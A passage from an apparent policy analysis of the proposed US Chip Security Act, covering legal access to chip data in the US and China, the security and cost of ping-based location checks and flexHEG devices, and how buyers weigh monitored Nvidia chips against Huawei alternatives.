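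Other laws let the government obtain data for criminal and intelligence investigations. The Cloud Act, which had worried the UAE, covers data that American communications and cloud providers control, but investigators need a valid order. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has allowed the government to make providers help it collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States, without a separate court order for each target. The 2024 renewal, which ran until April 2026, extended this duty to some companies that only have access to communications equipment. The power lasts only as long as Congress keeps extending it. Whether Nvidia would count as a provider is open to dispute, though the case is stronger when it hosts customers' telemetry in its own cloud than when it only sells a chip.

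A foreign company has few ways to resist such demands. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, did not protect a foreigner's property in Mexico. Secrecy rules may also prevent a provider from telling its customer about an intelligence order. The government may not need an order at all. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the government to stop smuggling.

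These laws are much clearer about handing over existing data than about building new tools. In 2016 a federal judge in California used the All Writs Act of 1789 to order Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it, and a judge in New York sided with Apple in a similar dispute. An American court might therefore refuse to make Nvidia write spying firmware, but a foreign buyer cannot count on that. Shao also discusses the bill alongside the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which exempts lawfully authorised work by American intelligence agencies.

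The surest protection is for the maker not to have the data. A maker ordered to hand over six months of a customer's telemetry cannot comply if the readings never left the customer's site or if it deleted them after a week.

### What Chinese law can compel

A buyer who rejects a monitored American chip may choose one from Huawei, a Chinese company. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for necessary help. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. It also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

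Rules on reporting software flaws may matter more to a chip buyer. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The rules probably apply to Huawei's AI servers. If so, Chinese officials could know about a flaw before customers in Riyadh or Jakarta had a patch, and could exploit it without ordering Huawei to install anything.

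Huawei denies that Chinese law can force it to plant backdoors, citing a 2018 opinion in which the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun found no such power in the statutes. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that the wording matters less than whether a company could refuse a demand from the party-state. American companies have fought their government in open court, and some have won, but there is no well-known case of a Chinese company refusing its government as Apple did.

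Even so, a Huawei chip with no location check would send its maker less data in normal use than a monitored Nvidia chip, so there would be less for a government to request. Buyers would be similarly exposed to updates from either company, because Huawei also controls its chips' firmware. For a Malaysian bank, the choice depends partly on whether it has more to fear from the US or the Chinese government. If it fears both, isolating its network will probably protect it better than changing suppliers.

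### Whether the check itself could be attacked

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objects that pings would endanger customers even if every government behaved well. Mark Dalton, who wrote its November analysis, argues that a worldwide system would create two new places where an attacker could try to break in.

Many AI chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside the chip that keeps data safe even from the server's owner and holds the keys for attestation. CSET compared ways of signing location replies with software, firmware or hardware. Software was the cheapest but least secure, and new hardware was the most secure but could not cover chips already in use. CSET recommended firmware, which Dalton calls the least bad of the three. He argues that a network path into the protected area would expose confidential data and defeat the area's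 purpose.

Attackers could also target the network of landmarks, either by flooding the servers with traffic until they stop working or by tampering with delays. Smugglers could put chips where the location estimate is ambiguous.

Supporters answer that the necessary functions already exist. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that cloud companies already use remote attestation, and says a software update could add location to it without creating new hardware vulnerabilities. CNAS (2024) cites related mechanisms in the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised applications, and at Google, which remotely checks whether attackers have compromised chips in its data centres.

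Dalton overstates the danger to the protected area. Remote attestation already involves a challenge from outside and a signed reply, and this has not defeated the protected area's purpose. The server can pass both messages along without exposing the chip directly to the internet. According to Tavenner, CSET rated pings highly partly because of their security, although a method that resists a cheating operator could still be risky for an honest one.

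But the supporters' reply also addresses only some of the risks. Even if the scheme adds no new hardware flaws, it adds new firmware, and a mistake in code that handles messages from outside could give an attacker a way in. Some controlled chips have no trusted execution environment to reuse, as Dalton notes. The reply also doesn't cover the landmarks, which would be new in any version of the scheme. Someone who broke into them could steal a map of the world's AI data centres or make thousands of honest operators appear to have lost their chips.

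Tampering with delays is less worrying than Dalton suggests if officials use reply times only to set a maximum distance, because slowing a reply makes the chip look farther away. His point about ambiguous places is stronger. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within roughly 1.3 ms to rule out China, and many chips located where their owners claim would reply too slowly.

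The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes a danger to the United States itself. Makers sell the same chips at home and to allies, so a flaw in the mechanism could expose the location of sensitive government and military systems, or let an attacker disable them. The June text exempts chips inside the United States, but the exemption helps only if makers leave the mechanism out of domestic firmware, and they usually prefer to maintain one version for everyone.

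Tao Burga argues for separating location checks from the power to shut down a chip. If the location check only signs replies, an attacker who takes it over would need to find a second flaw to switch off the chip.

### A checking device that both sides could trust

Some researchers want to replace the maker's monitoring with a device that neither the maker nor any single government controls. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called a flexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure that holds one or more AI chips and a separate "guarantee processor". Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work.

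The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, with access to everything going in and out. It would check claims about the chip's use and sign the results. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a response that would erase secret data, including the signing key, and could also destroy the chip. The designers want this response to be self-contained, with no way to trigger it remotely. The plans and code would be public.

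The design releases conclusions but keeps the readings behind them secret. Suppose two governments agree that no company may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Each guarantee processor would count the operations on its own chip, and the processors would combine their counts over encrypted links. The inspectors would learn only that the total was below the limit, without seeing the exact figure, the model or the data. Similarly, a device could confirm that a chip was outside certain countries without revealing its exact location.

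That is much less than Nvidia's telemetry program collects, but the guarantee processor has access to far more than the program does. If someone compromised the processor, the buyer could lose everything on the chip. The device could also enforce rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might have to install a firmware update about every three months, and would stop the chip from working if it did not. This is a kill switch, which could worry buyers. The proposal tries to make it acceptable by changing who controls the rules, which could be the chip's owner alone or a group of states that must agree on any change.

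No one has yet built a flexHEG that could resist a major government. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to be less secure and limited to simpler rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, engineers still need well-tested open designs for secure start-up and tamper protection, suitable devices for intercepting traffic between chips, and a reliable way to tell whether that traffic matches the work an operator has declared. Chip makers would then have to adopt the designs. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around technical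 checks of this kind until there is substantial progress.

### Why an open design is not enough

A published design lets a buyer's experts look for hidden functions, but they may miss a subtle one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers. Its method was public, yet many cryptographers suspect that the National Security Agency chose the constants so that the agency could predict the output. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rival countries design the device together and justify each choice, so that they could object to an unexplained number before it became part of the standard.

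The buyer must then verify that the product matches the design, which Britain found difficult even for software. Huawei paid for a centre near Oxford where security-cleared British staff examined its telecoms equipment. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that the staff could not confirm that the source code they had read was the code running on British networks, because they could not reliably rebuild the finished software from it.

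Hardware is harder to check because a buyer can't recompile a chip, and grinding one down to inspect its circuits destroys it. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and Baker and colleagues list checking whether a scanned layout matches its design files as an open research problem. Even a perfect match would apply only to the chip destroyed in the inspection.

Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample, perhaps one device in a thousand, and assigning the rest to customers at random so that nobody can steer altered chips to a chosen buyer. If a factory has altered n devices and inspectors test a share p of all devices, the chance of sampling at least one altered device is:

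1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If inspectors test one in every thousand devices and 1,000 have been altered, they have a 63 per cent chance of sampling at least one altered device. The chance falls to under 10 per cent if 100 have been altered, and to 0.1 per cent if only one has. These figures assume that testing always detects an altered device. Sampling could deter a factory from altering chips on a large scale, but a spy who wants one model may need only one altered device. For a 95 per cent chance of sampling at least one of 100 altered devices, inspectors would have to test about 3 per cent of production, and destroying that many chips would be very expensive.

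Inspectors would also watch the factories continuously under this plan. Countries that cannot agree on a single supplier could use two guarantee processors, one from each rival bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would then be of little use without a matching one in the other. A third country could rely on the device if it believed the two blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie accept that this would cost more, and both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure and the part that compares the outputs.

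### What would persuade a buyer

It will be years before flexHEGs can be used to resolve the objections of a buyer in Kuala Lumpur or Riyadh who has to decide whether to accept a ping check. Simpler measures could settle much of the argument, because a ping check does far less than a flexHEG and so leaves less to verify.

The maker could publish the firmware that handles location replies, along with instructions for building an identical copy. Nvidia has published the code of its Fleet Intelligence program, but that program runs on the server, not in the GPU's firmware. The maker could also keep a public list of every firmware version it signs and design its chips to reject any version not on it. A government could still order a harmful version, but the maker would have to list it publicly before any chip would accept it, which would give outside experts a chance to notice.

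Auditors the buyer trusts could test the firmware and inspect how the maker protects its signing keys. They should also spend several months recording what the chips send, because a short test could easily miss a dormant function. An audit could show that the location check sends only the data the maker says it sends, but it would not prove that a chip has no backdoor.

Buyers could run some of the verification servers themselves. A server in the buyer's data centre could collect each chip's reply and send the maker or BIS only a signed statement that all 5,000 chips had passed. To trust the statement, American officials might require the server to run an agreed program on protected hardware, and might keep the right to run occasional checks from their own landmarks. The buyer would lose a little privacy during those checks, but nobody abroad would have a continuous log of its chips.

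Legal limits would have to cover any data that still leaves the site. Congress could restrict location records to export enforcement, ban their use for intelligence, and require their deletion after a set period, such as 90 days. It could also bar agencies from using the Chip Security Act or licence conditions to force companies to add other functions to a location check. The June text contains none of these limits, although Commerce could adopt some of them in its regulations. A later Congress could repeal any limits written into law, so a foreign ministry that expects serious conflict with Washington would still have reason to keep its servers offline.

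## What monitoring costs and which firms bear it

Safeguards that might reassure a buyer, such as outside audits and a verification server in the buyer's own data centre, add to the cost of the location check. Some costs are fixed, so a company pays about the same whether it exports a thousand chips or a million. Others grow with every chip, shipment or site. A small company has fewer chips over which to spread the fixed costs, so a scheme that costs little in total can still be expensive for small firms.

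| Cost | Who pays first | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing firmware | Chip maker | New chip designs; hardly at all with sales |
| Landmark servers | Whoever runs the network | Area covered and precision wanted |
| Following up failed checks | Maker and operator | Number of chips and sites |
| Records and reports to BIS | Every firm in the supply chain | A basic system, plus each shipment |
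| Site inspections | BIS, exporter or operator | Each visit |
| Delay | Buyer, and a seller awaiting payment | Value of the order and time lost |
| Lost sales | Maker and its resellers | Customers who have an alternative |

### The price of a software check

The best-known estimate is from IAPS, which wrote in 2024 that a delay-based scheme using only software would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. AI Frontiers notes that the chips would need no new communication hardware. Transformer later gave the same figure as the possible cost of rolling out the firmware update, which is a smaller job than running the whole scheme.

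Whether $1 million is enough depends largely on the number of landmarks. Suppose an ordinary rented server costs $50 a month. Over three years, 39 landmarks, the lowest published estimate, would cost about $70,000, and 500, the highest, would cost $900,000. If each landmark had to be a dedicated machine in a guarded room, at $500 a month, the range would be about $700,000 to $9 million. The IAPS figure is therefore believable for a modest network that only has to show that a chip is not in China, but probably too low for a precise and well-protected one. IAPS warned that deciding where to put the landmarks was not trivial and that the plan would need regular revision as internet traffic changed.

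Staff who investigate alerts could easily cost more than servers. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, a million exported chips would have about 60,000 faults a year. If each fault stopped a chip from reporting and took someone an hour to explain, the work would require about 33 full-time staff. At $100,000 each, they would cost $3.3 million a year, or $3.30 per chip. The cost could be much lower, since many faults clear after a restart. Network failures would add more alerts, although one phone call might explain all the alerts from a site.

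Hoefer wrote that turning chip locations into useful security findings would require "vast infrastructure" and intensive verification. He seems wrong about the infrastructure but has a better case on verification, because a signal is of little use if nobody follows it up.

The trade associations have not given a figure for the cost of monitoring, but Semiconductor Engineering reports one from industry for a much simpler product. An analysis by Infineon, a German chip maker, found that location tracking would raise the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5. No one could sell many microcontrollers at that price if rivals still charged $2. But AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and an extra $3 would add 0.01 per cent to the price of a $30,000 chip.

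Delay could cost much more. If a buyer has borrowed at 10 per cent a year to pay for a $30,000 chip, each month the chip sits in a warehouse costs $250 in interest. On an order of 10,000 chips, a location check that added a month of paperwork would cost $2.5 million in interest, plus any lost business, however cheap its software was. A check that brought a licence forward by one week would save about $58 per chip, far more than the servers and staff in these examples would cost. But the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act does not guarantee faster licences, so exporters cannot count on that saving.

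### How CSET compared pings with inspections

IAPS estimated the cost of only one method, but *Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, compares physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings. The report assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

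Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the other methods fell short on security, and that some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. IAPS found that someone could fake a satellite signal for as little as $200. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could stage a video inspection or use AI to generate the pictures. These methods may cost less than sending an inspector, but a smuggler with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake could afford to defeat them.

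The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For each one, they modelled the cost of inspections and pings, and the expected number of diverted chips each would detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

As a hypothetical example, if one site visit cost $10,000, including flights and the inspectors' time, visiting 2,000 sites once a year would cost $20 million. An operator could also move the chips the day after the visit. Landmarks can ping all 2,000 sites every week at almost no extra cost.

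Because the result held across many scenarios, it probably does not depend on a single contested guess, such as the price of a visit. It still depends on the model's measure of success, because a method can detect more chips per dollar but fewer overall. If pings found 10,000 diverted chips for $5 million and inspections found another 20,000 for $20 million, pings would be twice as cost-effective. But the chips found by inspections would be worth $600 million at $30,000 each, so a government might sensibly pay for both methods.

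Pings also cannot detect some diversion. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so they cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. If a reseller in Kuala Lumpur moved 500 GPUs across the city to a company that BIS had not approved, the ping replies would look much the same, but an inspector at the approved site would find the GPUs missing.

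Feldgoise acknowledged that pings have serious limitations, and his team recommends supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results. He also said that location checks would deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but that nobody can know how much. The costs and benefits therefore can't be fully calculated, because some of the benefit would be the smuggling prevented.

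Avellar and Grunewald likewise suggest using pings first and sending inspectors, or asking for a video tour, when something looks wrong. In the invented example, if the landmarks left 100 sites to visit, the visits would cost $1 million. Staff to follow up alerts would add $3.3 million, and a third of IAPS's $1 million for the software would bring the total to about $4.6 million a year. If the sites held a million chips, that would be less than $5 per chip. Even at ten times that cost, a large exporter could absorb it.

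### Large and small chip makers

A smaller maker would pay much more per chip for the same work. The table below illustrates this with invented volumes and a price of $30,000 per chip. The upper row uses IAPS's ceiling of $1 million. The lower row assumes a $30 million hardware redesign, which a maker would need if its chips had no protected place to keep a signing key.

| Fixed cost | Per chip, if the maker exports 1 million | Per chip, if the maker exports 5,000 | Share of the small maker's price |
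|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, software only | $1 | $200 | 0.7 per cent |
| $30 million, new hardware | $30 | $6,000 | 20 per cent |

With software alone, monitoring costs the small maker 200 times as much per chip as the large maker, but the expense is still minor. A company that exports 5,000 chips at $30,000 each has $150 million in foreign sales and could probably afford $1 million. A cost of $6,000 per chip would take a fifth of that revenue, which few companies could give up. The small maker could not raise its price by that much while competing with a rival whose costs had risen by only $30 per chip.

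The effect on competition depends mainly on whether small makers can comply through software. The June text makes the worst case less likely, because it does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip. A maker without a protected key might be able to rely on site audits until its next design, when adding the key would cost much less than redesigning a chip just for that purpose.

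Managing compliance is another fixed cost. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would appoint a chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board. A new vice president will lead a team that assesses the national-security risks of products, services and customers, according to Voltgrid News. The board had created a committee on national security and export controls two weeks earlier. Nvidia can pay for this with a tiny share of its revenue. At a start-up with one popular chip and 200 employees, the same duties would probably fall to a lawyer who already handles the contracts.

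### Server builders, resellers and small clouds

Companies further down the supply chain would mostly have to keep records, investigate customers and let inspectors in, rather than write firmware. CNAS proposed that chip companies and their distributors strengthen their own checks, demand similar checks from the distributors they supply, and report these steps to BIS. It also proposed that companies notify BIS when they export or re-export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership. A server builder such as Dell can add chip serial numbers to its existing stock system, while a ten-person reseller may have to buy a system for the first time.

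Comparing the cost of monitoring with the price of a chip understates the burden on a reseller, which passes most of that price on to its supplier. Suppose a reseller sells 500 chips a year at $30,000 each and keeps 5 per cent, or $1,500 per chip. Hiring one compliance officer for $80,000 a year would cost it $160 per chip, which is about half a per cent of the price but more than a tenth of what the reseller keeps. A distributor selling 50,000 chips a year might need ten such officers, at a cost of $16 per chip.

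Inspections have a similar effect on small cloud companies. A $10,000 visit costs 10 cents per chip at a data centre with 100,000 GPUs and $156 per chip at one with 64. If the smaller operator had to pay for four visits a year, it would spend $625 per chip. If it rented its GPUs for $2 an hour and kept them busy 60 per cent of the time, it would take in about $10,500 per chip each year, so the visits would cost it 6 per cent of its revenue.

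Fleet Intelligence is free, but a neocloud that Nvidia requires to run it will still need someone to install the program, keep it connected, answer questions about missing chips and make sure customers' contracts allow the neocloud to share the data. Fleet Intelligence cannot verify the identity of H100s, so a company that uses them might need inspections as well. If small clouds are more likely to run older or second-hand chips, they would bear more of this cost.

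Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what will happen to a neocloud that refuses, according to Voltgrid News. A neocloud that refuses may be unable to become an official Nvidia partner. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify. A large cloud company with its own reputation could manage without partner status more easily than a new one trying to win its first customers.

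American firms with foreign branches face a related burden. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, gives the example of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia. Nvidia plans to apply Commerce's new rules on remote access worldwide, so its partners will have to learn who uses their servers as well as where the servers are. Avellar and Grunewald describe specialised subscription services that search company filings for hidden links to restricted buyers. A company with hundreds of customers can justify a subscription more easily than one with six.

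Evidence from other regulation suggests that monitoring would cost small firms more relative to their revenue. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened accounting rules, listed companies worth $75 million or less paid their auditors a median of $1.14 for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. An accounting audit is far more complicated than counting GPUs, so the ratio may not apply to chip monitoring. But in both cases much of the work is the same at a small company as at a large one.

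Official estimates of paperwork tend to leave out this kind of work. BIS has estimated that submitting one export licence application takes about half an hour. That may be fair for filling in the form, but it excludes the days a reseller could spend finding out who owns its customer. Commerce would have to estimate the hours needed for any new reporting duty under the Chip Security Act, and its estimate would be useful only if it included the time spent investigating chips that fail to report.

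Small foreign companies may also lack a voice in that process. The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires American agencies to study how many proposed rules would affect small businesses. BIS often issues export rules without such a study, because export law exempts it from the usual duty to propose rules first. The June text requires Commerce to propose its regulations before adopting them, so a study might be required. Even then, a reseller in Kuala Lumpur with no American operations would not count as a small business under the Act.

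### Lower costs without an easy loophole

Makers could narrow the gap in cost per chip between large and small companies by sharing landmarks. Suppose a landmark network costs $600,000 a year. A maker exporting 5,000 chips would pay $120 per chip to run it alone. If it shared the network with a company exporting a million chips and each paid according to its volume, both would pay about 60 cents per chip.

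A maker would not want a rival to run the shared network, since the logs could reveal where its customers are and how much they have bought. An independent operator could avoid this by identifying each chip with a code that only the maker can link to a buyer. Specialist companies would be glad to offer this service. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicts that location verification will become the main monitoring technique under the Chip Security Act, though GeoComply sells location checks and would benefit if it did. A shared network would also be a more valuable target for attackers, so some of the savings would have to be spent on protecting it.

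Independent auditors could spread the cost of inspections in the same way. Avellar and Grunewald discuss having BIS accredit private auditors to check exported chips, though no such system exists yet. An auditor based in Johor could visit ten small data centres in a week, without inspectors having to fly from Washington. BIS would have to guard against auditors being lenient with the companies that paid them, perhaps by assigning auditors itself and repeating a sample of their visits.

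Companies would also save money if they could choose their method. CSET recommends that BIS initially allow any method that meets its four criteria. A small cloud company with a good internet connection would probably choose pings, while one that kept its servers offline would need audits. The June text would treat companies less equally, because few small foreign operators could use the cheapest option, a company's own declaration.

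The simplest remedy would be to exempt small firms. Congress did this in 2010, when it permanently excused the smallest listed companies from one of the audits that Sarbanes-Oxley had introduced. Exempting small buyers of AI chips would be dangerous, however, because smugglers often work through small, newly registered companies.

In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced limits on chip exports to most countries, with an exception for small orders. A company in a country such as Malaysia could receive up to 1,700 H100s a year, or the equivalent, without a licence. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook valued that many chips at $42.5 million. It considered the exception a major gap because there was no limit on the total for each country, and it proposed a lower threshold. The Trump administration dropped the whole rule in May 2025.

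If the exception had survived, a smuggler could have obtained 10,000 chips through six shell companies. With a threshold of 100 chips, the smuggler would need 100 companies, each with an address, a bank account and a plausible reason to buy GPUs. That would be slower and easier to notice, but still possible for someone hoping to make hundreds of millions of dollars. Commerce could count companies with the same owner as one buyer, but it would then have to investigate ownership, the sort of expense an exemption is supposed to avoid.

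An exemption for small chip makers would be much safer, because a smuggler can register a new reseller in days but cannot create a new maker of advanced AI chips. If the exemption covered only makers that export up to 5,000 chips a year, at most 5,000 chips a year could go missing from each. Smugglers might come to prefer an exempt maker's products, in which case Commerce would need to end the exemption. Commerce would also have to stop a large maker from dividing its exports among subsidiaries to qualify.

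It would be better to shift the cost of checks away from small buyers than to exempt them. Pings cost very little per site, so even an operator with 64 GPUs could run them if its chips were connected and supported them. The maker or BIS could pay for a visit when a small site failed a check. Suppose a maker exporting a million chips supplied 5,000 small sites, and one in 20 needed a $10,000 visit each year. The visits would cost $2.5 million, which the maker could recover by adding $2.50 to the price of each chip.

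## Whether buyers turn to chips without the feature

The running cost of a location check is too small to determine which chip a large buyer chooses. Fear of what the check might reveal or lead to could still determine the choice, as could the quality of chips without the check. Buyers in different countries have very different alternatives.

### A simple model of the choice

A buyer takes the monitored chip if:

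advantage over the best substitute > perceived cost of monitoring

Buyers weigh a monitored chip's advantage in performance, software and price against the work of complying and the harm they expect from outside access. That harm matters only to the extent that it exceeds what they would expect from a rival chip. For example, a bank that thinks the Chinese government could get into a Huawei chip as easily as the US government could get into an Nvidia chip has no security reason to prefer either.

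A hypothetical telecoms company in Jakarta needs chips to run a chatbot for three years. All figures are invented and per chip. The monitored American chip does work worth $90,000 and costs $40,000 to buy and run, which leaves $50,000. The Chinese chip does 60 per cent as much work, worth $54,000. It costs $22,000 to buy and run, plus $2,000 for engineers to adapt the software, which leaves $30,000. The American chip's advantage is $20,000.

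Complying with the location check costs the company $1,000. The company also sees a 1 per cent chance that Washington will one day cut the chip off, which would cost it $300,000, so it counts an expected loss of $3,000. The perceived cost of monitoring is therefore $4,000, so the company buys the American chip. The table changes one term at a time.

| Change | Advantage of the American chip | Perceived cost of monitoring | Choice |
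|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $4,000 | American |
| Chinese chip does 80 per cent as much work | $2,000 | $4,000 | Chinese |
| Company puts the chance of a cut-off at 7 per cent | $20,000 | $22,000 | Chinese |
| Chinese chip arrives a year late | $38,000 | $4,000 | American |

A year's delay loses the company a third of the Chinese chip's work, worth $18,000. Given that loss, even a company that put the chance of a cut-off at 7 per cent would accept monitoring.

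The check loses a sale only when the American chip is otherwise better for the buyer, but not by enough to outweigh the perceived drawbacks of monitoring. If its advantage is larger, the buyer still chooses the American chip. If the Chinese chip would be the buyer's choice even without the check, dropping the check would not bring the sale back.

The effect of the same monitoring feature on sales can vary widely between markets, depending on the quality and supply of rival chips. In a hypothetical example, two countries have 100 buyers each, all of whom put the cost of monitoring at $4,000. In the first country, Chinese chips are weak and scarce, and the American chip's advantage is spread evenly across buyers from $20,000 to $60,000, so no one switches because of monitoring. In the second, Chinese chips are good and plentiful, and the advantage is spread evenly from minus $20,000 to plus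 $20,000. Fifty buyers there choose the Chinese chip with or without monitoring, and ten more choose it because of monitoring, so the American maker loses a fifth of the customers it would otherwise have had.

### Chinese chips at the end of 2026

Huawei's Ascend line is the main substitute, and the Ascend 910C is the model Huawei has delivered in quantity. *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that by mid-September Huawei had installed more than 1,000 910C "supernodes", which are groups of servers wired to work as one computer. Each supernode holds up to 384 chips, so the total would be roughly 384,000 chips if all were full.

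Huawei's newer Ascend 950 series has two versions. Huawei has launched the 950PR, which is mainly for inference (running finished models), but only in small volumes. The 950DT is mainly for training. In October, Huawei was still testing supernodes built from the 950DT and expected to deliver them in volume around the turn of the year.

Industry analysts consider Huawei's 950 series roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press report. When Huawei announced the series in September 2025, it listed the 950DT with 144 GB of memory, slightly more than the H200's 141 GB, but only about half the H200's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, still described the H200 as having capabilities that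 Chinese chips could not match, especially for training with Nvidia's software.

Comparing Huawei's chip with the H200 also understates Nvidia's advantage for many buyers. The H200 is the best Nvidia chip a Chinese company can legally buy, but an approved company in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh can buy Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead. American export controls therefore shrink Nvidia's advantage in China but leave it large in the Gulf, even though Huawei sells the same chip in both places.

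Moving AI software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips is getting easier. On 30 September the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek published components that let programmers use the same Python commands on both. 虎嗅网 cautions that a whole model cannot yet be moved automatically, because engineers still have to tune it and test its stability. *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that rapid change in AI may weaken the hold of Nvidia's CUDA platform. Guo has an interest in saying so, but DeepSeek's code is some evidence for his claim.

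Huawei's main weakness is supply. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in October that Ascend production fell far short of Chinese demand and that the company had no plan for a full overseas expansion. Prices have risen as a result. In September sellers were quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier. One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip's processor.

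In early December Huawei even asked prospective customers for its next training chip, the 960DT, to find their own memory, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). Few could easily do so, because the United States has restricted exports of this memory to China since December 2024. Huawei is designing its own memory and has moved faster on processors. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company brought the 960 training chip forward by three quarters. Huawei now expects it to be ready in early 2027.

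Other Chinese makers are also growing, but mostly at home. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its shipments to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 GPUs this year. It filled the order partly with chips it had meant for its own use, so it has few to offer buyers in countries such as Indonesia.

For now, most foreign buyers, like the Jakarta company, would get Chinese chips late. Huawei can still supply a few thousand chips for a government project it wants to win, and it has pursued such projects. A private data centre in Johor that wanted 50,000 chips next quarter would probably have to buy American chips. That could change within the life of the Chip Security Act, because its final rule would not be due until late 2027 and Huawei may have solved its memory problem by then.

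### The American warning against Ascend chips

Buyers of Chinese chips also run a legal risk. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips could violate American export controls. It cited General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to deal in goods covered by the controls when they know that a violation involving those goods has already occurred. Commerce argued that the chips' makers had probably used American technology without the required licences to design or produce the 910B, 910C and 910D. Under this argument, a company in Kuala Lumpur could break American law by running a chip it bought from a Chinese company.

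The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the department first said using the chips "anywhere in the world" could be a violation, but removed those words during a dispute with Beijing. The change softened the announcement more than the legal theory behind it, which still applied abroad. In *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, Stan (2026) observed in September that no government had yet tested the theory by publicly refusing to comply.

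The warning adds to the American chip's advantage, whereas a location check reduces it. In the case where the Chinese chip does 80 per cent as much work, the American chip's advantage is only $2,000. If the Jakarta company saw a 2 per cent chance of an American penalty that would cost it $300,000 per chip, the advantage would rise to $8,000, and the company would accept monitoring after all. A company that also needs Nvidia chips has more to fear than one that buys only from Huawei, because Washington could refuse it future licences.

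This complicates any claim that buyers are happy with monitored chips. Some may buy them because they fear being punished for buying the alternative.

### Nvidia's losses in China

Nvidia has lost more market share in China than anywhere else. Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that the company had about 95 per cent of the market before export controls. The brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia's share at about 40 per cent in 2025, roughly level with Huawei's, and predicted about 8 per cent for 2026, with Huawei at 50. Huang and Bernstein may not be measuring the same market, but the decline is clear. Xu said in October that Ascend had passed Nvidia by Huawei's own count, but he gave no figures.

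Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, attributes Nvidia's retreat from China's market to geopolitics and self-reliance. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect the retreat to continue.

The fall in H20 sales could reflect buyers' fear of monitoring, though there are other possible explanations. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the American licence requirement stopped shipments. Sales became possible again that summer, but in the quarter that ended in October they came to only about $50 million. By then, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged backdoors and discouraged firms from buying. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

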